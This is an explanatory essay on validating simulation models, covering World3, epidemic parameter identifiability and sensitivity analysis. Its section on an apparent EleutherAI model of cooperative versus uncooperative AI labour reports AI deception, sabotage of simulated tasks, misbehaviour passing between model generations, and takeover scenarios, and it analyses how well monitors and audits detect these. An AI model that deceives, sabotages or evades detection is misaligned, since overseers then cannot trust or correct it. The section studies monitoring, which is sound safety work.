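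Both sides of every equation should also have the same units, without any made-up conversion factors. A model with all its quantities on 0-to-1 scales passes most of this test automatically, so passing means little. In the small model, for example, subtracting L from C passes the test, but it only makes sense if one unit of regulation cancels one unit of AI capability, and it isn't clear what such a unit would be.

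A model should still behave sensibly under extreme conditions. If the small model is put on the 0-to-1 scale, with capacity starting at 0.3, the limiter at 0.2 and k = 0.55, the ratio is above 1, so capacity levels off. But it does so at 1.3, well past the point where the full model's assumptions fail. Capacity can therefore level off at an unsafe level. If the limiter starts out stronger than capacity, the equations make AI lose capability, whereas a pause would only stop it from gaining more.

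Another test is to remove a loop and run the model again. With the regulation loop removed by setting k to zero, capacity rises by 147 initial gaps in ten years, compared with 3.2 when k is 0.6. The optimistic result depends almost entirely on this loop, so the evidence for it needs the most scrutiny.

The fifth and last test is whether the model reproduces past behaviour. It is the easiest to pass for the wrong reasons, as the history of the best-known system-dynamics models shows.

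### World Dynamics and The Limits to Growth

In 1970 the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and academics, asked Jay Forrester to help study the world's long-term problems. He published the World2 model in *World Dynamics* in 1971. Dennis Meadows, Donella Meadows and their colleagues at MIT expanded it into World3, the basis of their 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth*. In the standard run of World3, population and industry grow until resources run short, then collapse before 2100.

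World2 has five stocks: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Hecox (1976) explains in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that every stock except natural resources has both an inflow and an outflow. Natural resources have only an outflow because Forrester treated them as irreplaceable. A stock with no inflow can only fall, whatever numbers the modeller enters.

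World3 has about 150 equations, but its projected collapse was still hard to avoid. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a chapter in a 1982 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the MIT team tried doubling the resources, doubling farm yields, strict pollution control, unlimited nuclear power with recycling, and perfect birth control. Some runs reached higher peaks, but none delayed the collapse beyond 2100. The chapter notes that technology could not substitute for resources in the model. It quotes a critic who said that the team had assumed limits from the start and only asked when and how the world would reach them.

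The team did find a stable future, but only by improving technology and also stopping the growth of population and capital. The same policies came too late to prevent shortages if they began in 2000 instead of 1975.

### Measurement without data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in his 1973 paper *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, writing that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the models, replies in *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018) that the modellers did calibrate their constants to historical data and left the data out of their graphs for clarity. Hecox also describes Forrester running World2 from 1900 to 1970 to make sure it followed historical patterns.

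These accounts are compatible. The modellers adjusted the whole model to match history, but they did not estimate each equation from data, which an economist would have expected them to do. Matching the years up to 1970 was also fairly easy, because population, food and industrial output all grew over that period, and any model built around reinforcing loops would produce such growth. Collapse depends on the balancing loops that take over later, and the historical data provide very little evidence about those.

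Bardi compares the approach to that of Newton, who proposed a law of gravity first and then checked it against the planets. Astronomers could precisely measure the orbits that Newton's law predicted, but World2 had no comparable data on global collapse because nobody had observed one.

In one test, Nordhaus took Forrester's equation for population growth, held crowding, pollution and food per person constant, and plotted growth against income. The resulting curve looked nothing like data from real countries. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that he had compared one link in the model with data in which everything else was changing too. When they ran the whole model, its birth rates were roughly consistent with the data.

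Forrester and colleagues were right that the equation for income alone can't be checked directly against data in which crowding also changes. Suppose that each step up in income adds one birth per 1,000 people when crowding stays the same, but that crowding rises along with income and removes two. The data then show births falling as income rises, even though the equation for income is correct. But this also makes the model harder to test. If only the combined output can be compared with data, many sets of equations could match equally well, so a match does not confirm any one of them.

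### Rerunning the model with different assumptions

A research group at the University of Sussex got access to the technical documentation and published a book-length critique, *Models of Doom*, in 1973. Cassen and Cointe (2022) report in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* that both the Sussex group and Nordhaus reran the models with small changes to the rate of technological progress, and that the collapse disappeared in some cases. The Sussex group also argued that the way World3 represented capital made overshoot and collapse typical, because the model had no prices and no way for people to adapt to shortages.

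The Meadows group answered that they had included technology in each relationship. They counted any technology that was already feasible, whether or not it was in use, and left out the rest because they did not want to rely on inventions whose side effects nobody could assess. This policy is reasonable for a cautious planner, but as a forecast it assumes that invention stops while population and industry keep growing. Leonard Ross and Peter Passell, two other critics, made the same complaint in an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974).

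Small models can show why this assumption matters so much. *Understanding World Models*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, recommended building them to check large world models, whose results ranged from mass starvation to prosperity for two or three times the population of the time. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, did this when the Meadows group published an updated version of World3. In his simplest model with technological progress, income per person grows at the rate

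g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1m) / 0.8,

where h is the rate of technological progress, n is population growth and m is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. The second term is the drag from fixed land, and the third is the drag from shrinking resources. Nordhaus set n to 1% a year and m to 0.5%, so the two drags cancel technological progress of 0.25% a year. The table follows from his formula and values.

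| Case | Growth in income per person | Income after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No technological progress | −0.31% a year | 0.73 |
| No progress, twice the resources | −0.31% a year | 0.80 |
| Progress of 0.25% a year | 0 | 1.0 |
| Progress of 1% a year | +0.94% a year | 2.6 |

Doubling the resources raises income by 9% once but doesn't change the growth rate, so 28 years of decline use up the gain. The MIT team's optimistic runs were therefore less informative than they looked, because they mostly made one-off improvements, when the assumption that could reverse the result was continuing progress. The Meadows group wrote in 1992 that overshoot and collapse was by far the most common outcome in thousands of runs. But runs with the same loops mostly test the parameters and provide little evidence about whether the loops are right. The section on sensitivity covers methods that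 also vary the equations.

Productivity in developed countries has historically grown by 1 to 2% a year, well above Nordhaus's threshold. But his formula optimistically assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lets other inputs replace resources fairly easily. With an elasticity below 1, a continuing decline in an essential resource eventually reduces output, unless progress reduces the need for that resource. The same parameter determines whether a shortage of computing power stops a software intelligence explosion. Nordhaus concluded that the dispute was "ultimately an empirical matter" and that critics would be wrong to say that collapse couldn't happen.

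MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, argues that the Sussex critics demanded precise data from the MIT team but relied on faith in future technology themselves. This criticism is partly justified, because the reruns showed that the collapse depended on an assumption about technology but didn't show that the opposite assumption was true.

### Forecast or illustration

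The two sides also disagreed about what the models were for. MacNeil quotes the MIT team's warning that their graphs were not exact predictions and only indicated "the system's behavioural tendencies". But Nordhaus points out that they also wrote in *The Limits to Growth* that without major changes growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That is a forecast rather than an illustration, so it needs evidence that the model's structure is right.

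The same argument came up over Earth4All, a more recent world model connected with the Club of Rome. Ragnarsdóttir, Sverdrup and colleagues (2024) set out what they saw as its flaws in *Earth4All system dynamics model (E4A) and Earth for All book (EarthforAll)*. The Earth4All team (2024) replied that no model could forecast the world's future with scientific precision, and that theirs illustrated the story in their book with two scenarios. They think we can learn "very little" from it about humanity's long-term future, but "much more than nothing". Accepting this defence means not quoting the model's dates as predictions. The pausing-AI team avoids the problem by presenting its diagram as the main result.

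### Comparing World3 with later data

Researchers can now compare World3 with five decades of data that its builders did not have. Resilience reports that Graham Turner found a good fit with the standard run, and that Gaya Herrington also found a good fit in a later update. Herrington's 2021 study compared data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution, with four scenarios. She describes her method in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*.

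The two scenarios closest to the data were one that continued past trends with twice the original resources and one that assumed very rapid technological progress. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise population and industry fitted worst. Growth stops within a few decades in both of the closest scenarios, but one then collapses while the other declines only moderately.

These comparisons are evidence against the claim that World3 was unrelated to the real world, and some evidence that the world has not followed the stabilisation path. They cannot show whether a collapse is coming, because the scenarios stay close together until about 2020 and most of the data come from before then. The time-horizon curves had the same problem. A fair comparison would also include a simple continuation of past trends. If that fits just as well, World3's good fit is not evidence for its feedback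 loops.

A harder test is to start the model at another date. The newsletter article *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* reports that when World3 is started in 1600 or 1800, it predicts a collapse about a century after the start date. As with the 15-nanosecond test of the AI 2027 model, this result is not decisive, because the modellers never meant World3 to describe those periods. But it suggests that the model's structure tends to produce a collapse from many starting dates, including dates after which no collapse occurred.

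More recently, another group refitted World3's parameters to newer data. Most of the peaks became higher and came a few years later, but the model still overshot and collapsed, as we would expect if the loops determine the kind of behaviour and the parameters determine its timing. In the original standard run, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s, so the next decade of data should be a much better test than the previous five decades, provided that modellers don't keep refitting the model in ways that delay the peak.

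## Checking whether the data can determine the parameters of a compartmental model

Researchers could only compare the combined output of World2 and World3 with history, and many sets of equations might have matched history equally well. Even within a single set of equations, many different parameter values can fit the data equally well. This is common in compartmental models because observers usually see only part of one pool, and the modeller has to infer the rest.

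A parameter is structurally identifiable if complete, noise-free data would leave only one possible value for it. It is practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data available narrow it to a useful range. Both depend on the model's equations and on which quantities people observe. If a parameter is structurally unidentifiable, more of the same data won't determine its value, so the modeller needs a different kind of measurement.

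### The procedure

The first step is to find which combinations of parameters the observations depend on. If a clinic's daily case count is the number of new infections multiplied by the fraction it detects, the count determines only that product, not either factor. For example, a steady 600 cases a day fits 1,200 daily infections with half of them detected, or 6,000 with a tenth detected.

The algebra is harder in larger models, but software can do it. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) uses such software to show that, in the standard epidemic model, a perfect count of new infections determines both the transmission rate and the recovery rate. In many published models, even perfect data would not determine the transmission rate. In *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020),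 Massonis, Banga and Villaverde checked 98 versions of the standard model and 157 versions with an added incubation stage. They found that perfect data would determine the transmission rate in only 59 of the first group and 101 of the second.

The next step is a profile likelihood, which tests practical identifiability. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values.

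1. Fix one parameter at a chosen value.
2. Refit all the other parameters and record the best likelihood.
3. Repeat this across a range of values and plot the results.

If the fit gets clearly worse on both sides of the best value, the data determine the parameter. The usual 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. A flat plot is a sign of structural unidentifiability, and a plot that is shallow, or flat on one side, is a sign of practical unidentifiability. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* treats the cut-off for "shallow" as partly a matter of choice.

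Refitting the other parameters is essential because changing one alone usually makes the fit worse, even when changing another would fully compensate.

### Early COVID-19 case counts

In early 2020, forecasts for Wuhan put the peak of the epidemic anywhere from mid-February to late March, and total infections anywhere from 50,000 to millions. Roda, Varughese and colleagues (2020), in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, concluded that unidentifiable parameters were the main reason. One of the group later set out the model in a thesis, Han (2023), *Mathematical Modeling of the COVID-19 Epidemics*:

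S′ = −βSI

I′ = βSI − γI − ρI

new confirmed cases per day = ρI

S is the number of people who can still catch the disease and I is the number of infected people without a diagnosis. The parameters are the transmission rate β, the recovery rate γ and the diagnosis rate ρ. At first almost everyone is still susceptible, so S stays close to its starting value S₀ and infections grow exponentially from their starting number I₀:

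new confirmed cases per day ≈ ρI₀ · e^((βS₀ − γ − ρ)t)

The case counts therefore depend on only two combinations of the four unknowns (counting I₀), the starting level ρI₀ and the growth rate βS₀ − γ − ρ. The table shows two settings that give the same values for both combinations in an imaginary city of 10 million people. Its figures come from solving these equations, not from the Wuhan study.

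| | Half of infections diagnosed | One in 20 diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rate ρ, per day | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Infected people on day 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed cases on day 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed cases on day 20 | 545 | 535 |
| Infected people on day 20 | 5,450 | 53,500 |
| Confirmed cases per day at the peak | 153,000 | 15,300 |

After 20 days the case counts differ by 2%, which no real testing system could detect. But one city has ten times as many infected people as the other, and its epidemic peaks 11 or 12 days sooner. A profile likelihood for ρ would be almost flat between the two cities' values, because changes in I₀ and γ can offset a change in ρ. The early case counts don't determine the total number of infections either. Both cities end with about 80% of people infected, but if γ + ρ were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same early growth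 would lead to only 58%.

Experience with other diseases would not have determined the diagnosis rate. According to Han, confirmed cases were between a fifth and a half of infections in the 2003 SARS epidemic, but may be as few as one in a hundred for seasonal flu. Adding detail to the model doesn't help in such a case. Using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, Roda and colleagues found that the simple model represented the Wuhan data much better than one with an incubation stage.

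Antibody surveys can detect past infections whether or not they were diagnosed. Researchers used these surveys to estimate that Canada had nine times as many infections as confirmed cases between April 2020 and August 2022, a ratio they could not have determined from case counts alone.

### When a longer record helps

As an epidemic runs its course, S falls and the curve bends, which gives the modeller more information. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, proved that a perfect record of a whole outbreak determines the parameters of the basic model. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person infects at first, τ the average time a person is infectious, and z the fraction of people who never catch the disease. Then

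early growth rate = (R₀ − 1) / τ

final rate of decline = (1 − R₀z) / τ

Dividing the second rate by the first removes τ. Since z depends only on R₀, the ratio determines R₀, and the growth rate then gives τ. The proof still works if officials record an unknown but constant fraction of cases, because scaling the whole curve changes neither rate.

Real data are much less informative. Shayak and colleagues fitted the model to New York City's Omicron wave, choosing a value for τ and refitting everything else, as in a profile likelihood. An infectious period of 2.9 days fitted with an error of 6.4%, and one of 25.6 days with an error of 5.9%. R₀ was about 1.5 in the first fit and 5.5 in the second, and the share of people who escaped infection was 41% in the first and 0.4% in the second. The two curves differ slightly, and only in the tail of the outbreak, where there are few cases. The rate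 of decline has to be estimated from that tail, so the parameters are structurally identifiable but not practically identifiable.

Parameters are harder to determine before an epidemic peaks, which is when forecasters have to work. Sauer, Berry and colleagues, in *Identifiability of infection model parameters early in an epidemic*, simulated a 100-day epidemic in a model with three unknown rates. Their method recovered the rates to within 0.1% in over 95% of attempts when it used data from the last 50 days, which included the peak. It could not recover them from the first 50 days, because early data determine little more than the growth rate.

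This can leave even the direction of an epidemic in doubt. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added lockdown to the standard model and fitted it to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted past cases well, but the lockdown ended the epidemic's growth in only 26% of the parameter sets consistent with the data. In the other 74%, it only slowed the growth. The curve of cases was already bending, but it bends in both situations. Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, before cases peaked around 18 April, so nobody can tell whether the original lockdown would have ended the growth.

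Castro and colleagues then repeated the fit on noise-free data from a simulated epidemic that the lockdown doesn't stop. They found that the forecasts still varied widely and concluded that better data are necessary but not sufficient. However, the fit gave only a 3% chance that the lockdown would stop the epidemic, so cleaner data helped considerably in predicting whether it would.

### EleutherAI's two-pool model

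Researchers have started to apply population models to AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives risk indicators from ecological models. Also in 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a compartmental model of human control over AI. David Johnston, who led that work, wanted to know whether the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI will stay mostly cooperative with human oversight.

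The model has two pools, cooperative and uncooperative AI labour. The pools contain work rather than AI systems, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both. Labour in each pool tends to produce more of its own kind in the next generation. The main quantities, with simplified symbols, are:

- **q:** the uncooperative share of AI labour.
- **h:** human labour relative to AI labour, which starts at 5 and shrinks as AI labour grows.
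- **k:** leakage, the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative labour.
- **u:** how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour.
- **D:** the fraction of misbehaviour that developers detect.
- **X:** the smaller fraction that they have also fixed.

If leakage is the same for people and AI, new uncooperative labour before any fixes is

G = k(1 − q) + kh + uq

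The terms are leakage from cooperative AI, leakage from people, and reproduction. Fixes stop a fraction X of this flow. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new labour:

q′ = 1.75 · ((1 − X)G / F − q)

F = (1 − q) + h + uq − 0.7XG

F is total new labour. The last term appears because 70% of the work intercepted by fixes is lost, while the other 30% becomes cooperative. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so q′ is the change in q per 2.7-fold increase in AI labour, not per year.

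Detection depends on the stock of problems that developers have documented and the stock they can't yet detect. D is the documented stock divided by the total. The undetected stock grows with automation and with the uncooperative share, so D falls if q rises. At the central fix rate, X is 56% of D.

### One observation, two unknowns

Developers observe only the product D · q. EleutherAI estimated this product at 2.5%, mainly from two sources. OpenAI's monitors had flagged deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of ChatGPT traffic, depending on the model, and Google DeepMind's audits had found sabotage in 2% to 3% of simulated tasks.

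No one has directly measured D. EleutherAI chose 50%, mainly from experiments in which monitors caught between 30% and 90% of hidden side tasks. If D is 50%, the 2.5% implies a true share of 5%. But the 2.5% also fits a much worse situation, which EleutherAI worked out for comparison.

| | Central case | Low-detection case |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Fraction detected | 50% | About 7% |
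| True uncooperative share | 5% | Nearly 40% |
| Leakage | 0.062 | About 0.47 |
| Later outcome | Settles near 25% | Near-total takeover |

EleutherAI doesn't consider the second case plausible, because 7% is far below its lower limit of 30% for detection. If detection is between 30 and 90%, the true share is between about 8 and 3%. This detection range rests on judgement about how well artificial tests represent real AI development. The observed rate alone gives a flat profile for D, because any value from 2.5% to 100% fits perfectly with a suitable value of q.

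EleutherAI calculated the leakage rate by assuming that today's share is roughly in balance and solving the equations for the leakage that would keep it there. The rate therefore isn't a measurement either, and an error in D changes q and then k. Such an error also affects the policy advice. In the central case, about three times as much monitoring keeps the uncooperative share below 10%, but at a leakage of 0.9, even 30 times as much monitoring and fixing leaves it just above 10%.

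More years of observed rates would help less than one might expect, because current data mostly reflect a part of the model that later stops mattering. Putting the central values into the equation for G gives the following breakdown, which EleutherAI does not report.

| Source of new uncooperative labour, before fixes | Today | At the 25% resting point |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from people | 74% | 0% |
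| Leakage from cooperative AI | 14% | 16% |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour | 12% | 84% |

People now do most of the work of building AI, so the observed rate mostly reflects their leakage. In the long run, human labour becomes negligible and the outcome depends mostly on u. EleutherAI set u to 1 "in the absence of strong empirical or theoretical constraints". Epidemiologists face the same problem when they have only the first weeks of case counts.

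EleutherAI also counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although most of it is not. Johnston expects more of it to become self-reproducing as AI improves. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends near 1.5% instead of 25%. Varying D alone would not reveal this error, because D affects only the amount of misbehaviour, not the kind.

### What the sampled runs add

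EleutherAI drew random values for seven parameters, including leakage, reproduction and detection, and followed each run until it settled. The share of uncooperative labour stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. Johnston calls the 10% threshold somewhat arbitrary and says the model becomes less informative above it.

The 35% depends heavily on how he drew the leakage rate for AI. The rate was between 0.006 and 0.22 in 82% of draws, and between 0.22 and 0.95 in the other 18%. He added the high range to include worlds in which alignment is very hard without letting them dominate the sample. Under the model's equations, no run with leakage above 0.22 can end below 10%, even with perfect detection and the lowest reproduction rate in the sample. Leaving out the high range would therefore raise the 35% to about 43%. No data determine how much weight that range should have, so the 35% describes the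 sample and does not estimate the probability of staying in control.

EleutherAI tested a simple rule for telling which kind of run developers are in, based on observed misbehaviour at the point where AI labour equals human labour. Of the runs where misbehaviour is then at or below today's 2.5%, 60% end well, compared with 35% of all runs and 29% of those where it is higher. When AI labour is five times human labour, 79% of the runs at or below 2.5% end well, compared with 22% of those above it.

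This makes the observed rate useful as a warning but not as proof of safety. For every good path in the sample, there is a bad path whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. Two points is a loose match when the observed rate is only 2.5%, so precise measurements might distinguish the two paths in some of these pairs. But current estimates range from 1 to 5%, and developers can't yet measure the rate precisely enough to do this.

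The rule might also work better if each run had its own baseline. EleutherAI started every run at a true share of 5% but let detection range from 30 to 90%, so the observed rate starts between 1.5 and 4.5%. A run with 90% detection therefore starts above the 2.5% line, although good detection makes a good outcome more likely.

### What the equations build in

If the leakage rate is positive, q must rise from zero, because G still contains leakage when q is zero and fixes never stop all of it. The model lets uncooperative labour leak out of the cooperative pool but includes no accidental flow in the other direction. Johnston leaves this out because mistakes can easily make AI less cooperative but are unlikely to make it more so. This is plausible, but it means the model can't be used to test whether the uncooperative share could fall to zero. With the central values, that share is still about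 5% even with perfect detection, because developers have fixed only 56% of the problems they know about.

The 25% outcome combines this leakage with falling detection. To separate them, hold the fixed fraction X at today's 0.28, keep leakage at 0.062 and reproduction at 1, and let human labour shrink to nothing. Setting q′ to zero then gives

q · (1 − 0.196G) = 0.72G, with G = 0.062 + 0.938q

The solution is q = 0.157, so the share settles near 16%. This figure comes from a separate calculation using the published equations and is not one of EleutherAI's results. In the full model, detection falls from 50% to about 34% by the time the share settles, which accounts for roughly the other nine percentage points.

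The same equations show why the 25% is so sensitive. The share rises when the uncooperative fraction of new labour is above the current share and falls when it is below. The table, also a separate calculation, leaves out human labour and allows time for detection to adjust.

| Current uncooperative share | Share of new labour, detection constant | Share of new labour, detection falling |
|---|---|---|
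| 5% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 12.1% |
| 16% | 15.9% | 17.1% |
| 25% | 22.7% | 25.0% |
| 40% | 34.4% | 39.2% |

With constant detection, an uncooperative share of 40% falls quickly because only 34% of new labour is uncooperative. The share tends back towards 25% only very weakly when detection falls, so a small change in any rate moves the equilibrium a long way. This fits EleutherAI's finding that slightly worse parameter values lead to full takeover, while halving the leakage keeps the share below 10%.

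EleutherAI also found that the speed of takeoff makes no difference to the path, only to how quickly AI development moves along it. This follows from an assumption. Let A be total AI labour and Λ the overall speed of its growth. The model multiplies both pools' growth by Λ, so in its simplest form

growth of uncooperative labour = Λ · A · (1 − X)G

growth of all AI labour = Λ · A · F

Λ cancels when the modeller measures change per unit of AI growth instead of per year. Johnston notes in his derivation that it would not cancel if part of the process ran on calendar time.

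Fixing problems might be such a part. He estimated the fix rate from Anthropic's published audits, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. Dividing an assumed five months per doubling of AI labour by this half-life gives his rate of 1.27. If AI labour doubled every three months and fixes still took as long, the rate would be about 0.76. EleutherAI reports that a rate below the central one leads to full takeover in the model. The cancellation therefore holds only if developers fix problems faster whenever AI development speeds up. Perhaps AI will make that possible, but the data don't show it.

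The paths are also smooth because the equations hold leakage and reproduction constant, so the share cannot jump. Johnston acknowledges this and notes that a sudden rise in leakage, which he reads into the AI 2027 scenario, would cause abrupt failure. He prefers constant leakage because he generally presumes that rates are constant, and because the audits behind his estimate already include tasks with conflicting incentives. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

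### The author's defence and proposed measurements

Johnston presents the model as a proof of concept for an early warning system, not a forecast of one likely path, and uses it to find the uncertainties that change the outcome. He argues that disagreement about a parameter doesn't invalidate the model, because the modeller can draw the parameter from a wide range, though he accepts that the results may not persuade decision-makers. This is a good reason to explore the model, but it doesn't add support for the 35% figure.

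His main proposal for solving the identifiability problem is that developers keep old AI systems, along with a representative sample of the work they did, and audit them again with each new generation of methods. The true share for an old system is fixed, so any rise in the observed rate must come from better detection. If the rate levels off, detection may be close to complete, in which case the plateau gives q, and dividing the original observed rate by q gives the original D.

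Suppose the first audit of a system finds a misbehaviour rate of 2.5%. If later audits level off at 5%, the first one detected half of the misbehaviour, but if they level off at 36%, it detected only 7%. Like antibody surveys, repeated audits would separate two factors that the original count could not separate. They would also give better estimates of leakage and, indirectly, of reproduction.

However, the answers would arrive late, and a plateau could also mean that audit methods had stopped improving. Developers would have to recreate old working conditions, which is difficult when an AI used live web searches. Johnston also suggests studying reproduction directly by tracing how traits pass from one generation of AI to the next, but he doubts that any single experiment could produce one reliable number.

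He finds support for one of the model's predictions, that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI system. In its reports on successive AI systems, Anthropic rescores some older ones with updated audits, and the scores tend to rise. EleutherAI read these scores from bar charts, and the AI that judged the behaviour changed each time, so stricter judging could explain some of the increase. Almost any model in which auditing improves would also predict this rise, so it supports the idea that detection is incomplete but provides little evidence about leakage or reproduction.

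Another prediction is a better test of the two-pool structure. If policy doesn't change, observed misbehaviour should start to curve upwards as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, because reproduction then adds to leakage. Johnston expects that researchers will, at the same time, find misbehaviour passing between models. Better detection or rising leakage could also produce an upward curve, so the evidence of transmission would matter more.

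## Measuring which inputs and equations move the result

EleutherAI drew random values for seven parameters and counted how many runs kept uncooperative labour below 10%. This kind of simulation shows how uncertain a result is, but not which inputs make it uncertain. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reserves the term "sensitivity analysis" for work that traces the spread in a model's output back to its inputs. The results of such an analysis are most useful alongside an inventory of the model. If the input with the largest effect is a judgement, better data on the other inputs won't improve the forecast much.

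### Changing one input at a time

The method that takes the least computation starts with every input at its central value. The analyst sets one input to its lowest and then its highest plausible value, records the output each time, and resets that input before moving to the next. A model with 33 inputs needs 67 runs. The results are easy to read because only one input changes at a time.

Varying one input at a time while holding the others at their central values can miss inputs that matter a great deal. Suppose a model is y = x₁·x₂, and each input can be anywhere from −1 to 1, with a central value of 0. Moving x₁ alone leaves y at 0 because x₂ is still 0, and moving x₂ alone does the same. The analyst concludes that neither input matters, although y can be anything from −1 to 1.

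Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how little of the input space one-at-a-time changes can explore. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube, changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside it, which fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs the equivalent figure is 0.25%, and the same formula gives a fraction of about 2 × 10^−16 for 33 inputs. One-at-a-time changes still give the right answer for a model whose inputs simply add up, but such models seem to be rare. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that only 7% clearly had a linear model, while 57 papers used one-at-a-time changes on a model that was clearly nonlinear.

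Takeoff models are nonlinear because their feedback loops multiply quantities. In the AI 2027 model, for example, changing the target horizon moved the date by 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one. An analyst who started from the superexponential curve and varied only the target would see just the 8-month effect.

### Morris screening

The Morris method makes one-at-a-time changes from many different starting points. Each change gives an elementary effect,

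dᵢ = (y after raising xᵢ by Δ − y before) / Δ.

The analyst picks a random starting point, changes one input, leaves it changed, then changes the next, until every input has changed once. For k inputs, this takes k + 1 runs. The analyst then repeats the procedure from new starting points and looks at the average and spread of each input's effects. A large average means the input has a strong overall influence. A large spread means its effect depends on the other inputs or the response is curved, but the method can't distinguish between the two.

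In the product example, raising x₁ by Δ changes y by x₂·Δ, so the elementary effect of x₁ is x₂. Its average is 0, but its standard deviation is 0.58, which shows the influence of x₁ that the method requiring less computation did not detect. Many analysts also average the absolute values of the effects, which gives 0.5 here.

In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) tried the method on a ten-parameter model of metal strength. With 44 runs, it picked out the same three parameters as methods that needed thousands of runs. With ten starting points, the method would need 340 runs for a model with 33 parameters.

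### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol developed, divide up the variance of the output. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, give two that analysts use most. The first-order index of an input is

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y),

where E is an average and V a variance. To calculate it, hold xᵢ at one value, average y over all the other inputs, and see how much that average varies as xᵢ changes. Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of xᵢ. It is therefore a good guide to what to measure next.

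The total index is

Tᵢ = E(V(y | all inputs except xᵢ)) / V(y).

To calculate Tᵢ, the analyst fixes all the other inputs, finds the variance that xᵢ still causes, and averages that variance over all settings of the other inputs. Tᵢ includes every interaction that involves xᵢ. If Tᵢ is 0, the analyst can fix xᵢ anywhere in its range without changing the result.

For y = x₁·x₂ with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1, each input has a variance of 1/3 and y has a variance of 1/9. With x₁ held fixed, the average of y is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is 0 for every x₁. The same holds with x₂ fixed, so both first-order indices are 0. With x₂ held fixed, the variance of y is x₂²/3, which averages 1/9, the full variance of y. So T₁ = 1, and by symmetry T₂ = 1. All of the variance comes from the interaction, so learning one input alone would not make y less uncertain on average.

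The standard method takes N(k + 2) runs, where N is the number of sample points and k is the number of parameters. With 1,000 sample points and 33 parameters, it takes 35,000 runs. For a slow model, Francom and Nachtsheim recommend fitting a fast statistical approximation, called an emulator, to fewer runs. In their example, an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs matched the results of two million runs of the original model.

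Forecast dates often have a long tail, and some runs never reach the milestone, so a few extreme runs may dominate the variance of the date, or the variance may be undefined. The probability of reaching the milestone by a given year is a better quantity to analyse. Sobol indices also assume that the inputs are independent. If they are correlated, analysts can use Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which someone could learn the inputs. In the product example, Shapley values assign half of the variance to each input.

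All of these methods depend on the ranges the modeller chooses for the inputs. Varying every input by the same percentage treats a careful measurement and a rough guess as equally uncertain. Researchers who did something similar with an energy model ranked its inputs incorrectly.

### What a Monte Carlo band leaves out

A modeller can run a model many times with randomly drawn parameters and plot the results as a band. The band shows only the uncertainty that the modeller put in. Puy and colleagues argue more generally that a model's uncertainty depends on its assumptions and is a property of the model, not of the world.

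The growth equation from the first section, x′ = a·x^(1 + b), shows how much this can matter. Suppose a modeller draws a evenly from 0.6 to 0.8 and sets b to 0. After ten years, x is between 400 and 3,000 in every run. A modeller who uses the same range for a but sets b to 0.1 gets values between 9,500 and 9.8 million. The two ranges of results do not overlap, and neither modeller would discover this by running more simulations with the same b.

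One solution is to treat the choice of equation as an input. Each run sets b to 0 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the Sobol indices are then calculated as usual. The table gives each input's share of the variance in the logarithm of x.

| Years | Growth parameter a | Choice of curve | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 76% | 5% |

In the first year, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the parameter *a*, but by the tenth year most of it comes from the equation. A better estimate of *a* would therefore improve a short forecast much more than a long one.

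Yliruka, Moret and Shah (2022) used this approach in *Detail or uncertainty?* on a model of how to heat British homes without fossil fuels. They treated the level of geographical detail as an uncertain input, like fuel prices, and ranked all the inputs by Morris screening. Geographical detail made almost no difference to the total cost, but it was the most important factor for the size of the electricity, gas and heat networks. Because a structural choice can barely affect one output while strongly affecting another, a claim that a model is "robust" needs to specify the output.

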